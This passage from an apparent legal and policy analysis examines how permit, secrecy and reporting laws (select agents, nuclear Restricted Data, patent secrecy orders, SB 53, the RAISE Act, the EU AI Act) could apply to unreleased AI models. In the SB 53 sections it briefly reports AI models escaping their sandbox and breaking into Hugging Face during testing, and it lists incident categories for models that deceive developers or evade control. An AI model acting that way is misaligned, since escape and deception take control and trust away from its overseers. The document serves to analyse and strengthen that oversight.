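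A drafter applying the select agent rules to AI models would have to change the definition of access. The rules count possession as access, and give the ability to "carry, use, or manipulate" an agent as examples of possession. Anyone who prompts Larkmoor's model uses it. Read literally, the definition would require an FBI check for every programmer who asks the model to fix a bug and, after a public launch, for every customer. The definition causes little trouble for pathogens because a person generally has to be near the material to use it. For a model, the law would have to distinguish people who can take the weights from people who can only ask questions. It would also have to classify testers of the helpful-only version, who don't get the weights but do receive dangerous answers.

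Inspectors could compare the accounts that can open the storage servers with the list of approved staff, much as they compare door records with approvals in a pathogen lab. They could also identify a stored model by its file fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one weight does. They would find it much harder to judge what a model can do. They could not tell from the files whether it can design a virus, and would need days of testing and the right experts to find out.

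### Copies that leave nothing missing

Nuclear accounting doesn't work for model weights. If a thief copies Larkmoor's model, the original stays where it was and the inventory difference is zero. Larkmoor also copies the model constantly. It saves backups and snapshots and may run the model on dozens of groups of machines at once, so the number of copies could change every hour for legitimate reasons.

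Pathogens are a better comparison because they also multiply. Someone could take a trace of anthrax culture and grow more elsewhere, and the vial in the lab would still look full. The programme therefore controls who can reach the freezer and records who opens it. The eight false losses in 2024 suggest that the inventory mostly catches paperwork errors, though it also requires staff to account for each vial they take out.

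A law could treat storage systems the same way. Larkmoor would register the servers allowed to hold weights and could copy the weights freely among them. Moving weights to any other machine would need approval, like a transfer between labs. Limits on outgoing data, like those in the SL5 draft, would make the rule easier to enforce. These custody rules answer most of the objection about copying, as long as no one steals the weights.

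A stolen model would be harder to contain than a stolen pathogen. Thieves can send it to another continent overnight and make further copies for almost nothing, whereas a culture can die in transit and needs a lab and somebody who knows how to grow it. A permit for models would still be worth having, but almost entirely as a way to prevent theft.

### A danger that appears after training

The government can list anthrax as a controlled pathogen because scientists know what it does. A developer may not learn that its model can plan a cyberattack until after training, when it already possesses the model. If the law punished unregistered possession of "a model capable of severe cyberattacks", the developer could break it without knowing. Requiring knowledge, as the pathogen offence does, would avoid that problem but give the developer a reason not to test what its model can do.

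Medical labs face a similar problem, because an unregistered hospital lab can discover anthrax in a patient's sample. The law doesn't treat the staff as criminals, but they must report the discovery, keep the sample secure, and transfer or destroy it by a deadline. The programme received 1,484 reports of identified agents in 2024, some of them from registered labs. A similar rule for AI could give a developer a few days to report a dangerous test result, restrict access to the model and apply for a permit. The rule would also have to require the tests that reveal such results. It would work less smoothly than the medical rule, because a hospital loses nothing by destroying a sample, while a developer might have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its model.

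A stronger reply is to impose the security duties before the danger exists. A lab that registers for Ebola must follow the rules even while it holds no virus. Similarly, the law could require Larkmoor to have secure storage and approved staff before it started a large training run, whatever the model turned out to be able to do. Some of this effort would go on models that proved harmless, but that seems acceptable when the alternative is to start setting up security after the model is finished.

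The rules on restricted experiments are a narrower precedent. They require a lab to get permission before it tries to make certain pathogens more dangerous. The law could similarly require Larkmoor to get permission before deliberately training a model on virology or hacking, but this would not cover skills that emerge from general training.

### Lists that fall behind

The threshold for botulinum toxin can stay fixed because the toxin's potency doesn't change. A threshold for models based on training operations becomes outdated as developers get more capability from the same amount of computation and as ordinary models exceed it. No existing model reached the threshold in 4E091 when BIS set it, but within two years Chinese officials proposed the same number for a rule aimed at models already in use.

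Even a list that changes slowly can fail. In 2004, Congress tied the offence of unregistered possession to two numbered sections of the health department's regulations. Three months later the department reorganised the regulations and moved ricin to a different section, but the statute was not updated. In 2017, a Georgia man drove to a hospital after trying to make ricin and getting some on himself, and officers found a substance in his car that tested positive for it. A judge dismissed the possession charge because the statute no longer covered ricin. The House Judiciary Committee's *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019) describes the case in support of a correction, which became law that July and closed a gap that had lasted fourteen years.

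An AI law could avoid that mistake by referring to whatever list the agency currently maintains, as the corrected statute does. But the agency would have to update the list far more often than health officials update theirs, and process applications faster. In 2024, the programme had twelve applications for new registrations left over from earlier years, received three more and approved seven. If each new snapshot of Larkmoor's model needed its own amendment to the certificate, the company would either stop work or continue without applying for the amendments.

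### One model, many lawful uses

Fewer than 9,000 people in the United States have approved access to select agents, and ordinary office work doesn't require them. But a model that can find a new security flaw in a computer can also repair it, translate a contract or help a student. Requiring a strict permit for every use of the model would therefore be far more burdensome than requiring one for every use of Ebola.

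A test based on purpose wouldn't help much. The U.S. Code makes it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that protective work, genuine research or another peaceful purpose doesn't reasonably justify. That rule catches someone who can't explain why he has ricin, but Larkmoor would always have an explanation for having its model, and the explanation would usually be true.

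Pathogen law treats some versions of the same pathogen or toxin differently. An official can exempt a weakened strain from the rules, but the exemption ends if somebody restores its virulence. Approved medicines that contain a listed toxin are also exempt when people use them as the law allows. A similar rule for AI would let staff use Larkmoor's model freely with its safeguards on but require a permit for the helpful-only version.

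The analogy with weakened strains holds for people who can only log in to a model, but not for people who have its weights. Restoring a weakened strain would take great skill, whereas anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals. A permit that covered the weights of Claude Mythos 5 but not those of Fable 5 would therefore leave the same capabilities available through Fable 5's weights. It would be sensible to require approval to hold any version of the weights, and to regulate prompting according to which safeguards are on.

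### Permits for companies and computing sites

Issuing the permit to the company would reduce many of these problems. Officials wouldn't have to decide whether each snapshot is dangerous or amend a certificate whenever training produces a new snapshot. As with the weapons register, they could require any company that trains models above a certain scale to declare who owns it, where it keeps weights and who is responsible for them. The threshold would still need updating, but companies change more slowly than models, and an outdated threshold would do less damage if it only meant that a few extra companies had to register. A $3,000 fee would be trivial for any of these companies.

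With such a register, the government would know that Larkmoor exists and has a powerful unreleased model, but the register wouldn't keep the model safe. The government would also need to protect the register, since a thief could use a list of where companies keep their weights.

A permit for computing sites could add the security rules. The select agent certificate already applies to a specific place, and large data centres are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. But Larkmoor's model runs in Oregon while the people who control it are in San Francisco, and an official in Oregon might not know what they are doing. If Larkmoor rents the servers, their owner controls the building and the network while Larkmoor controls the accounts, so each would need a permit for its own part.

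Site permits would also miss small operations. Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it, so a thief could use stolen weights in a building no inspector would think to visit. A specialised biology model might never need a large site. Pathogen registration doesn't find secret freezers either, but it makes lawful holders careful and gives prosecutors a simple charge against anyone caught with unregistered pathogens.

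A microbiologist needs approval to keep the bacteria, but pathogen rules don't restrict knowledge of how to grow them, and it would be unfair to expect them to. Weapons rules exempt companies from registration if they produce only unclassified technical data. A permit for weights would likewise leave Larkmoor's researcher free to use what he remembers. Nuclear law is the exception, because it can treat knowledge as secret even if a private scientist worked it out alone.

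## Secrecy laws for dangerous knowledge made in private

Most government secrecy rules wouldn't apply to discoveries made with Larkmoor's model. Under the president's executive order on classified information, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. If an engineer used the model to find a flaw in a common cipher, and no government contract paid for the work, officials couldn't classify the result under the order.

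US secrecy law generally doesn't cover knowledge made in private, but Congress has made exceptions for nuclear knowledge and patent applications. Since the 1970s, officials have also tried to restrict private research on cryptography. In late 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, reportedly asked AI labs to stop their cryptography research.

### Secret from the moment it exists

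The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category of secrets called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* describes the category as covering "all information concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information on these subjects is excluded only if officials have declassified it or removed it from the category. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, Congress carried over the rigid controls of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, when it passed the original act in 1946.

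Restricted Data is secret from the moment it is created until an official releases it, whereas other information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Lawyers therefore call Restricted Data "born secret" or "born classified". Read literally, the Atomic Energy Act covers even a new nuclear bomb design that a physicist works out privately, with no clearance and no government money. Her notes would be Restricted Data before anyone in government knew they existed, whatever her citizenship.

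The Energy Department's regulations are more cautious. Under the rule in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1045.90*, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. The decision must be in writing, and the department must then announce it publicly, though the notice needn't give details. It's hard to see why anyone would need to decide this if the information were secret from the moment it was created. In practice, the holder at least learns from the decision whether the information is restricted. The department used this power in 2001 for a laser method of enriching uranium developed by an Australian company, Silex Systems. That may be the only publicly known example.

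The act mainly restricts what the holder may tell other people. Anyone who passes on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for life. Someone without that intent, but with reason to believe the data will be used that way, faces up to ten years. The government can also ask a court to forbid a disclosure in advance. But these provisions don't make it a crime for a physicist to keep her own notes or continue her calculations. She would need a licence to keep plutonium. She can't escape the act's restrictions by posting the design online, as she might under the export rules, because publication doesn't declassify Restricted Data.

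An AI model could produce Restricted Data too. If Larkmoor's testers asked the helpful-only version how to improve a warhead and it answered correctly, the answer would fit the definition even though no person wrote it. The testers would struggle to check the answer because the information they would need is classified. Anthropic dealt with this in 2024 by letting the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the US nuclear stockpile, test Claude on a top-secret system.

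### The hydrogen bomb article

The main court test of the born-secret idea was *United States v. The Progressive* in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a clearance, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb works from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article. The Energy Department said that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, so the government sued.

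Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March. He accepted that the act's ban on communicating Restricted Data covered a magazine article, and he didn't find the act too vague or too broad as the government applied it. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage free speech, perhaps for a short time, while wrongly allowing it might help to bring about a nuclear war.

The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

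The only ruling is a preliminary one from a single trial judge, and no higher court has said whether the government can treat an idea as secret when a private person worked it out from public sources. The case is better evidence of how such a law works in practice. The injunction bound one magazine for six months and failed when somebody else reached a similar answer. An order against one AI lab would probably fail in the same way if several labs were working on the same problem.

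### Secrecy orders at the patent office

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies when an inventor files a patent application. It would apply, for example, if Larkmoor filed for a patent on a new method of defeating encryption.

1. The patent office screens the application and shows it to defence agencies if publishing it might harm national security.
2. If an agency concludes that it would, the patent office orders Larkmoor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent.
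3. Larkmoor may not disclose the invention or seek a patent abroad without permission. A person who does so deliberately faces up to two years in prison.
4. The order lasts for up to a year, but the office can renew it every year for as long as the agency says the danger continues. Larkmoor can appeal to the Commerce Secretary.
5. Larkmoor can claim compensation from the agency for the harm the order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. If it thinks the offer too low, it can sue for more.

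Around 6,000 of these orders were in force in the early 2020s, most of them renewed from earlier years. They cover both government-funded inventions and purely private work. In 1978, at the NSA's urging, the office issued orders against a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and a voice scrambler that a group in Seattle had built with its own money. The inventors protested publicly, and the government withdrew both orders within months.

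Larkmoor can avoid all this by not applying for a patent. Patents require inventors to publish how their inventions work, which doesn't suit a lab that wants to keep its methods from competitors. Trade secret law protects those methods without an application. Filing only in another country wouldn't help, since an inventor generally needs a licence to file abroad for something invented in the United States. The act therefore covers the companies that were willing to tell the government what they had made.

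Nuclear law requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy to report it to the government within 180 days, unless they file a patent application in that time. No similar duty covers an attack on a cipher or a method of training a model.

### Cryptography and the voluntary bargain

Academic research on codes grew quickly in the 1970s, and the NSA had no legal power to review papers before publication. Its director, Bobby Inman, asked for talks with universities, and the American Council on Education set up a study group in 1980. In 1981 the group recommended that researchers send their papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes or a delay but could not require them, and authors who ignored the scheme faced no penalty. Davida, who had fought the secrecy order on his own device, sat on the group and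 dissented. He thought even voluntary review would hold back a science that private companies and citizens needed.

The government had more control over computer code, through export rules. In the early 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department told him that the program was a munition and that he would need a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that requiring a licence was a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs.

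Bernstein won in the trial court and again in May 1999, when a panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled for him by two votes to one. The panel observed that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. It objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no real review by a court. The decision covered only encryption source code and left open whether other software counts as speech.

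The full appeals court agreed to rehear Bernstein's case and withdrew the panel's 1999 opinion. In January 2000 the government relaxed its encryption rules, and the case went back to the trial court, which dismissed it in 2003 after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. People still cite the case for the principle that code is speech, but the withdrawn opinion is not precedent. A better authority is *Junger v. Daley*, in which another federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code but did not decide how far the government may still regulate it.

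### The request to stop looking

By the summer of 2026, AI models had become useful for attacking cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, and Anthropic published both.

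The journalist Jim VandeHei reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.

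The New York Times made the request public on 3 December. According to the summary of that story in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to halt the work and leave anything further to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency.

Two days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had promptly reported the findings, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal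 models from helping with new attacks.

The statement didn't announce a pause or mention the NSA's request. It cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, which is close to an argument against a pause.

But there probably was a pause. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites unnamed sources who say all three companies had stopped AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had reportedly been on hold since October and Google's at a near standstill since November. VandeHei is less sure that all of them complied. The accounts are compatible if the companies stopped searching for new attacks but kept testing models before release, which the joint statement defends as good practice.

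The same Reuters sources said that the NSA was considering much more:

- US security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work
- a first look for the agency at any significant code-breaking result
- limits on what commercial customers can do with AI to find weaknesses in ciphers

Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) said the NSA had "directed" the companies, but that its legal authority to do so was unclear.

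### Which power could the NSA have used?

No report published by 8 December names a statute, order or regulation behind the request. None of the obvious candidates fits well. Restricted Data covers only nuclear subjects, and a secrecy order requires a patent application. BIS could send an is-informed letter like the one Anthropic received in June. That might keep the findings from foreign staff, but it couldn't stop American employees from continuing the research among themselves.

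The closest existing law may be a section of the espionage statutes that punishes disclosing classified information about the codes and code-breaking of the United States or a foreign government. It defines classified information as whatever a US agency has specifically designated for limited distribution on national security grounds, and doesn't expressly require the government to own it. The NSA could try to designate a lab's attack on a cipher that federal agencies use. That would be an aggressive reading of the law, since officials normally designate information under the executive order on classification, which does require government ownership or control. The section also forbids only disclosure, so the lab could keep looking for attacks.

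Security clearances would give the government more control. People who receive one sign a lifelong promise not to disclose classified information. In 1980, the Supreme Court enforced a similar promise against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, even though his book contained no classified information. If Larkmoor did its cryptography under an NSA contract, the agency could classify the results as work produced for the government, and the company would have consented to a restriction that Congress never enacted. One of Reuters' sources warned that some foreign cryptographers could then lose access to their own work.

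For now the arrangement seems to depend on cooperation, as the paper reviews of the 1980s did. It goes further than those reviews, because Inman's scheme let researchers finish their work before the NSA saw it. The companies also have more to lose by refusing. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime but thinks it looks like smart, proactive governance. He may be right, but a company that objects to a secret request has no order to challenge in court, and outsiders can't tell whether the agency treats competing companies equally.

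### Keeping a finding secret or stopping the search

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, particularly when defenders need time to fix a system. Goldwasser objects to slowing discovery. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and a government can't assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument matches how cryptographers have worked for decades. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) adds that limiting the search for weaknesses could leave Americans and their government more exposed.

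The security reply is that labs are attractive targets for theft, and an attack that was never developed can't be stolen. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the research and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees which code-breaking research.

The benefit of a pause depends on how far behind everyone else is. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days, and said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months. Those estimates are about general ability, so a rival could reach a particular mathematical result much sooner or much later. But Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems to the new cryptography until the first half of 2027, and they are probably faster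 than most hospitals and banks. If the 90-day figure is roughly right, a long pause would leave American defenders knowing less while foreign labs caught up.

Keeping a finished attack secret while people replace the old ciphers is much easier to justify. Unlike a bomb design, the attack loses most of its value once the systems are fixed, so the secrecy need not be permanent. The government's warning of 2 December showed that officials can tell people to upgrade without publishing the attack.

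### Could the law make weights or findings secret?

A lawyer could argue that the existing nuclear law covers Larkmoor's weights. If the model can write a working bomb design, the weights in some sense contain "information concerning" atomic weapons, but they also contain information about tax law, French grammar and everything else the model learned. Classifying them would turn an ordinary product into a nuclear secret, and the Energy Secretary would probably have to treat every sufficiently capable model the same way. The definition fits a particular answer, such as a bomb design, far better than it fits the weights.

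Congress could instead create a new secrecy category for AI. Free speech law would be less of an obstacle to covering weights than to covering findings. A mathematical proof that a cipher is weak is plainly speech, and the Supreme Court is very reluctant to let the government stop publication in advance. In 1971 it refused to do so even for the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War leaked by a former government analyst. People don't read model weights to learn ideas, so the panel's reasoning in Bernstein's case applies to weights only weakly. A developer could correctly argue that publishing weights lets other researchers study a model, but a rule about how a company guards files it doesn't want to publish barely restricts speech.

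Vagueness is the bigger problem for findings, because people must be able to know what a criminal law forbids. Restricted Data covers a few subjects that a physicist would recognise, but "dangerous AI knowledge" could mean almost anything. Even a narrow category, such as "methods of breaking widely used encryption", would cause trouble if the information were secret from birth. A number theorist might prove a harmless-looking result, email it to a friend and learn a year later that it was the missing step in an attack. Weights are easier to define, by the computation used to train them or by test results, although those thresholds go out of date.

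A law based on the patent model could leave a finding unrestricted until an official ordered the holder in writing to keep it confidential. The order could expire after a few months unless the official justified renewing it, and the holder could appeal to a court and claim compensation. These provisions would address most of the vagueness objection and some of the judges' concerns in Bernstein's case. A court might still strike down an order forbidding a mathematician to publish her own proof, but the government would have a better case for a short delay while hospitals and banks changed their software.

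A secrecy order can't work until an official knows there is something to restrict. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings even though no law appeared to require it. Larkmoor might not report its own. The order would also restrict only what Larkmoor tells other people, so the company's engineers could obey it and keep using the model to look for the next attack.

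## Duties to report on internal use in California, New York and the EU

California already requires some AI developers to tell the state about dangers from models that only their own staff use. New York will do so from 1 January 2027, and the EU AI Act may already do so, depending on how one reads it. These laws don't make developers wait for permission. They apply regardless of nationality, so they can cover engineers who are citizens, whom export rules leave out.

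### Who California covers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure BIS had used in 4E091. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold, whether or not it plans to release the model.

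Most duties on internal use apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. OpenAI and Anthropic are well above that, but Larkmoor might not be. A lab that sells nothing can spend billions of dollars of investors' money on training and have almost no revenue. The legislature wanted to spare small companies behind the frontier, but the revenue test could also exempt a leading lab because it doesn't release its models. A test based on spending would work better for developers of unreleased models.

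Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the section on penalties mentions only large developers.

### What a large developer must write and send

Suppose Larkmoor trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earned $600 million last year from older products. It must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident has to involve one of three things:

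1. The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. With no meaningful human supervision, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The framework must also describe how Larkmoor secures unreleased weights and how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". Larkmoor writes the framework and chooses its own danger thresholds, but the law requires it to comply with the framework after publishing it.

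Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing, Larkmoor must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The duty to carry out an assessment is less direct, because SB 53 prescribes no test and only requires the framework to describe how the company "approaches" the risk. If Larkmoor's framework promised one light review a year, the company might have little to summarise.

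SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Giving an outside evaluator access for testing doesn't count as deployment. So Larkmoor could use its model internally for years without publishing a report on it.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If Larkmoor did its cryptography research for the NSA, a secrecy clause in the contract could override its duty to tell California about the risks.

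### Incidents that nobody has to report

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
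2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

If a thief copied Larkmoor's weights but hadn't yet hurt anyone, SB 53 would not require Larkmoor to report the theft, whereas a pathogen lab has to report a missing vial immediately. Legislators narrowed the bill in 2025 so that some kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The same amendments made the internal-use assessments confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

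When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Mission Local. The law's deception category, which covers models that deceive their developer, requires no injury. It excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was measuring hacking skill. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore oversimplifies when it says that the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The state could still have reached the same answer under the deception category, because breaking through a barrier isn't obviously the same as deceiving the developer.

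The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and that none of these triggered the law either. Californians learned about them because the companies voluntarily disclosed them. KQED points out that other developers' silence doesn't show that their models have never escaped.

### Staff who raise the alarm

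SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel and give whoever made a report monthly updates on its investigation. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

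*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. The Assembly's analysis confirms that legislators removed contractors from coverage. At Larkmoor, the people who run the biology tests would probably qualify, but the outside evaluator would not.

The engineer who uses the model to write code would probably not qualify either. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported that Larkmoor had broken its own framework, but she would have less protection if she reported something dangerous that the framework allowed. This gap is serious for internal use because ordinary users may be the first to notice a model misbehaving, as some of Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview.

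### What is public, and what the state can do

A developer on the default schedule would have sent its first summary by about the end of March 2026. The emergency office accepts the summaries and incident reports through its California Cybersecurity Integration Center page. The office doesn't appear to have published anything about the first summaries, including how many companies sent one.

SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests, and only officials who need to know may read the summaries. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor can see incident reports, perhaps with trade secrets removed. From January 2027 the office must send them an annual report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed, but that report doesn't have to mention the internal-use summaries.

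Some secrecy is sensible, because a summary describing gaps in Larkmoor's monitoring would help a thief. But the office could say how many developers had filed and whether any had missed a deadline, since neither fact would help anyone steal a model.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. A large developer can be liable for failing to send a report, making a false statement or breaking its own framework. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI responded by addressing how the group had read the framework's wording. The group could make the accusation because OpenAI had published the framework and released the model. If Larkmoor broke a promise about a model that only its staff could use, a watchdog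 would have no released model to compare with the promise.

SB 53 doesn't let the emergency office demand documents or inspect a lab. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has wider powers under other laws. After opening an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. By November the break-in was widely known. Bonta sued the company that month, arguing that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

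### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul had already agreed with the legislature to amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of SB 53, including its thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and four kinds of incident. It differs mainly in how the state will administer the law.

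| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one has happened |
| Register of large developers | None | Yes, renewed at least every two years |
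| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Regulations | Only to accept equivalent federal incident rules | General power to implement the act and consider more reporting duties |

A new office in the Department of Financial Services will keep New York's register of large developers. Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, it must file a statement naming its major owners and the people officials can contact. A developer that doesn't file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, and the office will publish a list of developers that have filed. The register is something like the register of weapons makers, although the statement doesn't have to list the company's models.

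New York can also share internal-use summaries with other government bodies. BIS could learn of an unreleased model from one of these summaries and issue an is-informed letter like the one Anthropic received in June. California's clause on sharing reports mentions only incident reports and reports from covered employees.

But the RAISE Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Larkmoor works in San Francisco, Oregon and London, so the act wouldn't cover its model. If one of its engineers moved to Brooklyn and used the model from home, the company might be operating it partly in New York.

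Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the policy research group IAPS, concludes that the break-in probably fell below the reporting thresholds in all three states.

### Reading internal use into the EU AI Act

Pistillo (May 2026) calls it an open question whether the EU AI Act covers internal deployment. The act distinguishes between an AI model and an AI system, which is roughly a model with the software and tools that make it usable. Pistillo examines four routes by which the act might cover a system that stays inside the company that built it.

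The most direct argument that the EU's AI Act covers unreleased models is based on the company's own use. The act applies to providers who put an AI system into service in the EU, and Kwon and Casper explain that "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use". If staff at a lab in Munich use its unreleased model in their daily work, the lab has arguably put a system into service, even if it has no customers.

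The act can also cover a company outside the EU if somebody uses its system's output inside the EU. Suppose Larkmoor's model writes a program in Oregon and Larkmoor sells the program to a hospital in Lyon. Nobody in France can prompt the model, but the hospital arguably uses its output. The argument would be weaker if the model had only suggested ideas to a human programmer. Pistillo also considers companies that use a system from an office in the EU, and systems that a provider places on the market.

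Covering the system wouldn't achieve much by itself, because the act's heaviest duties for systems apply to particular high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess what the act calls systemic risks. The act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. But the scope clause covers these models when a provider places them on the market, and doesn't mention putting them into service.

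According to Kwon and Casper, Pistillo's solution relies on Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the act. The recital treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff normally use a model through a system that gives it access to the company's code or other tools, so the act would cover most internal models.

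However, the recital also says that the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to offering a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A lab whose model writes the code for its commercial chatbot would struggle to use this exception, while a lab with no products could use it more easily. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't create a duty on their own, so this one is an uncertain basis for regulating unreleased models.

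### The research exemptions

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. A lab could argue that a model it never sells always stays in this stage. Pistillo argues that the stage ends when the company starts to rely on the model for its own work. This is persuasive for a model that drafts contracts or maintains servers, but less so for one that the lab only tests, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test.

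Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. According to Kwon and Casper, this exemption is meant for things like a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the fault. Following Pistillo, they think a model that speeds up work on commercial products shouldn't qualify.

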